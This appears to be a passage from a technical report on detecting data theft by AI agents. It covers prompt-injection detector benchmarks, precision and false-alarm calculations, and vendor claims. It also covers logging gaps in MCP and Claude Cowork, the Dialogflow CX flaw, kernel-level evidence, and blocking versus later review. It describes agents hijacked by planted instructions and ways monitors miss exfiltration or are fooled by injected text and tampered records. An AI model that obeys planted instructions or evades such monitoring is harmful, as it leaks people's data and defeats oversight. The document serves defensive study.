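PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. The data also contains most of the attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those no more often than attack texts that were not in its training data (52.1% against 55.8%). Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and the benchmarks, but Horizon-Labs had been trained on tool results with planted instructions. Training on the right kind of document seems to help a detector more than training on the exact words of an attack.

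At their default thresholds, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless results, and since a task usually involves several results, it would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks.

False alarms were more predictable than detection. A detector that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too (rank correlation 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). This is useful because a company can measure a detector's false alarms on its own harmless sessions before buying it, but would need real or staged thefts to measure recall.

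All these tests are about hijacked agents. None involves an employee who tells the agent to steal, so they can't show how many of a detector's alerts about insider theft would be correct. AlignmentCheck's results are especially unlikely to carry over to insider theft, because the departing employee's agent does what she asked. The 2% prevalence is an assumption.

### Adding an investigator

One way to reduce false alarms is to have a low-compute detector flag sessions and an agentic investigator check them. Suppose the combined detector runs on 10,000 sessions, 200 of them hijacked. Suppose the investigator confirms 80% of the real cases it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. The 80% and 5% rates are assumptions, not test results.

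| Stage | Hijacked | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged by the detector | 154 | 1,882 | 7.6% |
| Confirmed by the investigator | 123 | 94 | 57% |

Precision rises from about 0.08 to 0.57. Total recall is $0.771 \times 0.8$, or about 0.62, because a hijacked session has to pass both stages. In terms of the earlier equation, each stage multiplies the ratio of true to false alerts:

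$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.771}{0.192} \times \frac{0.8}{0.05} \approx 1.3.$$

If the investigator instead examined every session, it would find 80% of the hijacks, but with a precision of only 25%, and it would run 10,000 investigations instead of 2,036. Freitas and Gharib report that Microsoft's agent uses a median of $2.04 in language model tokens per investigation. At that price, the first stage cuts the bill from about $20,400 to $4,150.

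The calculation assumes that the investigator is no more likely to misjudge a harmless session the detector flagged than any other harmless session. That is optimistic, because the harmless sessions a detector flags tend to be the ones that look like theft. At a 5% error rate, the investigator would misjudge 490 of the 9,800 harmless sessions if it reviewed them all. If its errors are unrelated to the detector's, only 94 of those 490 are among the sessions it receives. If all 490 are, precision falls to 20%, even though both tools' error rates are unchanged.

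Correlation can also raise recall. If the hijacks the detector catches are the obvious ones, the investigator may confirm more than 80% of them, and total recall could reach 77%. Precision would still be only 24% if all 490 errors fell among the flagged sessions.

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if the models came from different companies.

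In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others outvoted it too often.

Exam questions are only indirect evidence about security alerts. The 60% figure has no direct equivalent for alerts, because a verdict of "theft" or "not theft" has just one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure is how often both models are wrong about the same session. The closest evidence comes from the two versions of AlignmentCheck, whose flags agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. But much of that agreement may come from cases where both were right.

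The best way to make the errors less alike is probably to give the investigator evidence that the detector lacks, such as who owns account 5519 and whether a manager approved the transfer.

### Why Microsoft's 80.1% is a different kind of figure

The 80.1% precision of Microsoft's investigator can't be compared directly with the combined detector's 7.6%, so the figures don't show that Microsoft's investigator is ten times better. Microsoft's figure comes from customers' grades of alerts about incidents that its software had already singled out. The combined detector's figure would apply if the detector examined every session and 2% of sessions were attacks.

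The combined detector also had a precision of about 80% on its own test set, where half the sessions were attacks. To reach 80% at a prevalence of 2%, a detector's recall would need to be about 200 times its false-positive rate. The combined detector's recall is only 4 times its false-positive rate. The ratio for Microsoft's agent could be anywhere between 4 and 200, because Freitas and Gharib do not report how many of the investigated incidents contained hidden activity, or how often the agent raised an alert when there was none.

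### "Near-zero false positives"

Vendors make much stronger claims. In July, MIND (2026), a company that sells DLP software, announced AI agents, including one that investigates incidents and another that builds classifiers for a company's sensitive data. It said that organisations using its product report "near-zero false positives". The announcement doesn't give the number of alerts, the test period or how anyone decided which alerts were false.

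Without these details, the phrase is ambiguous. If it means a low false-positive rate, most of the alerts could still be wrong. For example, in 10,000 sessions with 10 thefts, a detector with 80% recall and a near-zero false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce 8 correct alerts and 50 false alarms, for a precision of 14%. If the phrase means that nearly every alert is correct, that would be a remarkable result, but a product can achieve it by alerting only in the most obvious cases and missing the rest.

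The supporting material does not settle the question. Hill's (2026) company blog post, *MIND AI DLP agents*, repeats the claim and quotes satisfied customers, but the quotes are about saving time and effort. A March press release in which the consultancy Frost & Sullivan praised MIND limited the near-zero figure to "certain deployments". Help Net Security's *MIND AI DLP Agents automate DLP classification, investigations and remediation* repeats the July announcement and adds no evidence.

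Paladin Capital Group, an investor in MIND, credits the reduction in false positives to the software's engine for finding and classifying sensitive data. A "false positive" may therefore mean a file that the software wrongly classified as sensitive. By that standard, an alert about the approved handover would be correct because customers.csv does contain customer data, even though the analyst would have spent time on an authorised transfer.

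*Nightfall's Best AI Agent Security Platforms for Generative AI Applications in 2026*, published by another DLP vendor, ranks Nightfall's own product first and cites a precision of 95%. It also describes an internal test on more than 5,000 data samples per detector, in which Nightfall's detectors had about twice the precision of comparable ones from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and raised about a quarter as many false alerts.

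These two claims can't both describe the same test. If all the detectors find the same number of real cases, doubling precision cuts false alerts to a quarter only when precision rises from about 33% to 67%. If Nightfall's precision were 95% and its competitors' half that, it would have raised about one false alert for every 21 of each competitor's. Nightfall says its figures come from different sources, so the mismatch may not be an error, but a buyer shouldn't combine them. The test used samples of data such as personal details and card numbers, so, like MIND's claim, it seems to be about recognising sensitive content rather than detecting theft.

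The security company CrowdStrike (2025) uses another measure, claiming that its AI sorts security alerts with "over 98% accuracy". Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, including easy dismissals. If 2% of alerts were real, software that dismissed every alert would be 98% accurate and catch nothing. The share of real alerts is probably higher in CrowdStrike's case, but a buyer would need to know it to interpret the accuracy figure.

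## What can the detector miss, or see too late?

The error rates in published tests apply only to sessions the detector received. A company also misses thefts that leave no usable record. If 70% of thefts leave a usable record and the detector flags 80% of those, the company catches 56% of all thefts.

### Unknown agents and private devices

Suppose the employee runs an agent on her home computer and signs in to the CRM from there. The company has no sensor on that machine and no logs from the agent. The CRM still records a bulk export under her name, but the company has no record of the conversion or the write to the outside drive. The remaining evidence shows only a salesperson exporting contacts, which is harder to interpret than a trace with unfamiliar tools in it.

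Nobody knows how common this is. Help Net Security's *Cyberhaven launches Agentic Data Security to track and control AI data use* repeats Cyberhaven's figure that adoption of agent apps on endpoints doubled in a year to 60% in May 2026, without explaining what the 60% is a share of. Cyberhaven's new product is meant to find unapproved agents on computers, in browsers and in the cloud, but the announcement gives no figures for how many it finds. The product presumably can't inspect computers that the customer doesn't manage. Customers can partly reduce that risk by blocking CRM sign-ins from those computers.

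A company that monitors an employee's computer can still miss instructions the employee sends to an agent from a phone. DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats, tested this with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. In *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity*, DTEX's researchers typed instructions into a phone app, which relayed them to the agent on a Windows computer. DTEX's sensor on that computer could not read the prompts. If the employee in the CRM transfer had used a phone this way, the investigator would lack the employee's request, which is the best single piece of evidence for narrowing down the four histories.

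### What the Model Context Protocol and Claude Cowork record

Approved agents can also leave records with little detail. Many of them reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, whose current version dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies calls and results that contain everything needed for a trace, but the software at one end of the connection has to save them.

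The July version of the Model Context Protocol removes the session identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server can no longer rely on the connection to group the calls it receives. This matters less for the CRM transfer, because the old identifier covered only one client's connection to one server. It would not have linked an export from the CRM's server to a write on the drive's server.

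The new version partly makes up for this by standardizing the names of the fields that carry an OpenTelemetry trace identifier. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) preview of the release, a trace can now follow a call from the agent's application through the server to whatever the server contacts next. An analyst could join the export to the write if the application used one trace for the whole request and both servers passed the identifier on. The names are a convention, so this tracing depends on every vendor in the chain adopting them.

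The maintainers have also deprecated the protocol's logging feature and recommend OpenTelemetry instead. The feature will keep working for at least a year, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. The same release helps monitors by requiring HTTP requests to carry the tool's name in a header, where a company's gateway can read it without opening the message. A server's developer can also copy chosen arguments into headers. If the drive's developer did this with the destination account, the gateway would have the field that a sequence rule needs.

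A detector's view of Claude Cowork depends on two settings. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork exports nothing until an administrator enters the address of a log collector. What it then exports depends on a second setting, which is off by default in current versions of the desktop app.

| Detail of the CRM transfer | Default export | With content capture |
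|---|---|---|
| Employee's e-mail address | Yes | Yes |
| Whether each call succeeded, and how long it took | Yes | Yes |
| Whether she approved the call or a standing permission allowed it | Yes | Yes |
| Which Model Context Protocol server and tool the agent used | Apparently not | Yes |
| Row limit and destination account | No | Yes |
| Her request | No | Yes |

With the default export, an analyst might see that three calls succeeded but not that one of them involved the CRM. Content capture works for ordinary sessions that start in the desktop app, but sessions that start on the web or a phone send only the default fields, whatever settings the administrator chooses.

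Enterprise customers can also get full transcripts of Cowork sessions, including prompts and tool calls, from the desktop, web and mobile apps, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The service, which is in beta, is a large improvement on March, when Anthropic warned customers not to use Cowork for regulated work because its activity appeared in neither the audit logs nor the Compliance API. It still leaves out some of Anthropic's other agent sessions, such as those that run through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

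### The Dialogflow CX flaw

Some activity happens where customers can't turn on logging. Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer-service chatbots, is one example. Developers can add Python code to a chatbot, and all the chatbots in one project that use this feature run their code in a shared environment that Google manages and its customers can't inspect.

*Rogue Agent* (2026), from the security firm Varonis, found that anyone with permission to edit one of these chatbots could take over the shared environment, read conversations with the other chatbots, and send those conversations to an outside server. The environment had open internet access, so a customer's network controls against exfiltration did not apply to it.

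Google's logging service recorded neither the takeover nor the malicious code, so the logs could not show the theft itself. Varonis calls detection "nearly impossible", but its advice shows that the logs could still contain some traces of the attack, including the edit that made the theft possible. It tells customers to search for past edits to their chatbots, especially by unusual users or at unusual times, and for failed requests with error messages that malicious code might have produced.

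Because using the flaw required an edit permission, The Hacker News (2026) concludes that the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Varonis knows of no real attack before then, but this is only mildly reassuring because an attack would have left so little evidence.

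If the agent in the CRM transfer had run in such an environment, the company might have had the CRM's record of the export but no record of the write. A sequence rule needs both steps, so it would not have fired, and a sequence detector would have scored only a routine export. The company can at least monitor changes to an agent and limit who can make them.

### Employee or agent?

A complete log can still leave it unclear who acted. In one of DTEX's simulations, the agent worked in Salesforce through a browser where the employee was already signed in. Any record under her account would look the same as if she had clicked the buttons herself.

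DTEX separates the two by looking at which program started which. When Cowork was active, the Claude desktop app always launched a second program with recognisable settings, and the agent listed the other programs on the computer at every turn. DTEX's *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration* adds more general signs, such as bursts of new processes, network traffic at regular intervals, and file activity when nobody appears to be at the computer.

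DTEX warns that its broadest search, for keywords associated with agents, raises more false alarms than the others and is meant only for a first survey. Another indicator relies on snapshots that agents take of the command line, and DTEX expects it to be precise mainly among employees who aren't developers. At a company that has approved Cowork, every ordinary session matches the pattern. If 300 employees each run ten sessions a day, there will be 3,000 matches daily, so a match can add detail to an alert but isn't enough to justify one by itself. DTEX credits one of its rules with "high recall and precision" but gives no figures.

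The sensor also can't observe what happens inside a container, a sealed environment in which some agents run, though it can detect the programs that manage the container. In the simulation where the agent archived files, DTEX could not directly determine which files the agent had read, and Windows attributed the new archive to the operating system instead of to Cowork.

Proof that an agent made the CRM transfer would only rule out the employee copying the list by hand, because the agent makes the transfer in all four histories. To find out why the agent made it, an investigator needs the prompt and whatever the agent read. According to CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat*, a company that doesn't log prompts may be unable to tell whether a leak came from an agent's error or a malicious instruction.

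Cowork's record of approvals helps a little. If the employee approved the write to account 5519, she had a chance to see where the file was going, though people who approve dozens of actions a day don't read them all. Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent's software should name itself in each request, so a server could log that name beside the employee's account, but a program could give a false name. The protocol's maintainers are discussing a way to prove that a person is present. This would distinguish a supervised agent from one running alone, but it would not show what the person wanted.

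### Steps in different places

DTEX's Salesforce simulation involved agents from two companies, Anthropic and Salesforce. Claude's browser plugin asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, to summarise at-risk sales opportunities. The summary went to the clipboard, and Cowork pasted it into an Outlook draft. Salesforce would have the detailed record of the first half of this sequence, and Anthropic would have the detailed record of the second half. A detector that received only one company's log would see either the summary or the e-mail draft, but not the connection between them.

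Time can separate the steps as well. The sequence rule described earlier allows an hour between the export and the write, and ChainWatch's rules look back over ten calls. A longer window catches slower transfers but also connects actions that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose an employee's agent writes to an outside account once per eight-hour working day on average, at random times and for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one such write follows an export within $h$ working hours is

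$$1 - e^{-h/8}.$$

That comes to about 12% for a one-hour window, 63% for a full day and 99% for a working week. A rule with a one-week window would flag almost every bulk export this agent makes.

A better remedy is to link the steps by the data or the destination instead of by time. A running total for each outside account, like the cumulative scores described earlier, would include everything account 5519 receives from any agent in any session. If it receives 400 customer records in each of ten sessions, the total reaches 4,000 even though no single session stands out. The contractor's account in the approved handover would reach the same total, so someone would have to check who owns the account and whether the transfer was approved. The total would also be incomplete if any session wasn't logged.

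### Tool calls compared with operating-system records

A tool can do something it doesn't report to the agent. The table converter in the CRM transfer might return customers.csv and also send a copy elsewhere, but the trace would contain only the conversion. The operating system would still have handled the extra network connection, because its core, the kernel, receives a system call whenever a program opens a file, starts another program or sends data.

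*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) measures what these records add. The researchers collected 4,047 sessions of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, some harmless and some with one of 17 kinds of attack. Each session ran in its own container, where a sensor recorded an average of about 3,500 system events. They also kept each session's list of available tools and the agent's transcript.

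The researchers turned each session into 57 numbers from the system calls and 29 from the tool calls, mostly counts and rates. Some of their ten detectors used these numbers, while others were language models that read a text version of the session. They trained or prompted each detector without one family of attacks, then tested it on that family, and repeated this for seven families.

XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.750 with system calls alone, no more than that with tool-call records alone, and 0.850 with both. Combining the records gave the best result for seven of the ten detectors. But the highest score, 0.922, came from a small language model that the researchers trained only on system calls, so adding records doesn't always help.

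The benefit depends on the kind of attack. The next table gives the ten detectors' average AUROC on four kinds, this time with examples of every kind in the training data.

| Attack | Tool-call records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool secretly copies credentials to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Tool or agent reads credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Agent or tool sends data to an attacker's server | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
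| Retrieved document contains a misleading reference | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

In the first row, the theft never appears in the agent's transcript, so detectors that read only the transcript do little better than guessing. In the last row, the attack changes only text, so it produces few distinctive system calls.

The labels may favour system calls somewhat, because a session counted as malicious only if the recorded evidence matched a signature of the attack, and for some attacks that signature came from the system calls. King and colleagues tested this by also counting sessions as malicious when the attack ran but matched no signature. AUROC changed by −0.045 to +0.010, so the choice of labels doesn't explain the main result.

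The detectors were also tested on 592 sessions of a different agent with a different model. XGBoost still scored 0.842, but another detector fell to 0.662 because it relied on temporary files that the first agent always created and the second often did not. Static rules did badly throughout. The standard rules of Falco, an open-source monitor for servers, scored 0.572 on system calls, which is close to guessing.

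System calls would probably add little for the CRM transfer itself. The kernel would record the agent's connections to the two web services, but the customer records and the number 5519 would normally be encrypted in transit. System calls would be much more useful if a tampered tool sent out a second copy. The study also leaves out agents in desktop applications, such as Cowork, and activity that spans several sessions. Its detectors judge a session after it has finished.

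### Evidence that an attacker can influence

Attackers can write some of the text that a detector reads, and in some systems they can alter or remove the records it uses. A language model that reviews a session may read the same hidden instruction as the agent. In the CRM transfer, the detector could receive a false explanation for the export, or no record of it.

Developers limit this in several ways. Meta's AlignmentCheck does not show tool results to the model that judges the agent. The Model Context Protocol requires an agent's software to treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless the tool comes from a trusted server. King and colleagues built their numerical features from counts instead of names, so renaming a tool or file does not change them.

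The detector can also miss exfiltration if someone tampers with its records. In March, Cowork kept its conversation history on the user's computer, where a dishonest employee could reach it. Anthropic's Compliance API now supplies a transcript from the company's servers. King and colleagues' sensor runs inside the same container as the agent, which is less secure, and they assume that it works. They note that an attempt to interfere with the sensor would appear among the recorded system calls, but their detectors do not yet look for one.

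An investigator can also compare records that different organisations keep. If the agent's log shows no export but Salesforce shows a bulk job of 4,000 records, the mismatch is a reason to investigate.

### Transfers in seconds, investigations in minutes

Even with complete and accurate records, an alert can arrive after the data has left. The CRM transfer takes 20 seconds, while Microsoft's investigator takes a median of 28 minutes per incident, long enough for the agent to repeat the transfer 84 times.

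A theft that requires the agent to operate several applications takes longer. In DTEX's two simulations, the agent took 24 minutes to get a Salesforce summary into an Outlook draft and 10 minutes to archive and transfer the files. CyberScoop reports this as 10 to 30 minutes spent preparing to exfiltrate the data. That fits the e-mail, which the agent never sent, but the 10 minutes include the transfer of the archive. Alex Desmond, a director at DTEX, told CyberScoop that the same kind of work took "a couple of hours" six months earlier.

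A company that sells monitoring software staged these two runs, so they give only a rough idea of the speed of a real theft. Even so, an investigation of median length that began with the first step of the longer simulation would have ended four minutes too late. The runs also show that speed alone won't identify an agent's theft. *Agentic AI can move data in under 30 minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports DTEX's finding that the activity looked similar to legitimate work.

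Slowing the agent down can give the detector more time. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to limit how often agents call their tools. This has no effect on the CRM transfer, which needs only one call to the CRM. A limit on rows would work better. At 200 rows a minute, the export would take 20 minutes, but the marketing team would have to wait just as long for its mailing lists.

### Judging before the action or reviewing afterwards

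A company can check each action before the tool runs, or it can review the session later. Only the earlier check can keep customers.csv from reaching account 5519. With a later review, the company can still discover the theft, cut off the agent's access and work out which customers to warn.

The usual objection to judging early, that the evidence is incomplete, applies mainly at the export, when the session could still become an internal report. Just before the write, the trace already contains the export, the conversion and the arguments of the pending call, including the destination account. It lacks only confirmation that the write succeeded. A later reviewer's main advantage is time to consult other records, such as who owns the account.

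The cost of wrongly blocked work also matters. Suppose the evidence gives a probability $p$ that the pending action is theft. If wrongly blocking it costs $c$ and letting a theft through costs $d$, blocking is cheaper on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{c + d}.$$

If a wrong block costs £40 of a salesperson's time and losing the customer list costs £20,000, the company should block whenever the probability of exfiltration exceeds 0.2%. Even alerts from the combined detector in the earlier tests, with its estimated precision of 7.6%, would justify blocking.

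The formula leaves out how people respond. That detector would interrupt 188 harmless sessions in every 1,000, and employees who lose work that often will ask for exemptions or turn to agents the company doesn't know about. Few real figures exist for this disruption. Cyberhaven promises to stop sensitive data from leaving without discouraging the use of AI, but its announcement gives no rate of wrongly blocked actions. The closest measurement is the drop in completed tasks that Meta reported for AlignmentCheck.

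Asking a person to approve an action is a milder form of blocking, and whether it helps depends on who answers. The Model Context Protocol recommends that someone always be able to refuse a tool call. It also advises software to show the user a tool's inputs before the call, to avoid exfiltration. A server can also pause a call and request confirmation, so the drive could do this before a write to an unfamiliar account.

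| History | The employee confirms the write | Her manager confirms the write | Someone reviews the session the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing employee | Data leaves | Manager can refuse | Data has left |
| Hidden instruction | Stopped if she reads the request | Manager can refuse | Data has left |
| Wrong drive | Stopped if she recognises the account | Stopped if the manager checks the account | She can delete the file |
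| Approved handover | Delay of a few seconds | Delay until the manager answers | No delay |

Asking the employee to confirm a transfer takes little effort and guards against accidents and injections, but not against theft by the employee herself. Asking her manager to confirm covers all three kinds of unauthorised transfer, but is too slow to require for every outgoing e-mail. A company could require the manager's confirmation only for bulk transfers to outside accounts and review the rest later.

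The software could also do the slow checks in advance. If managers register a contractor's account when they approve a handover, the software can check account 5519 against the list of registered accounts in a fraction of a second. The approved transfer then goes through at once, and the other three wait for a person to review them.
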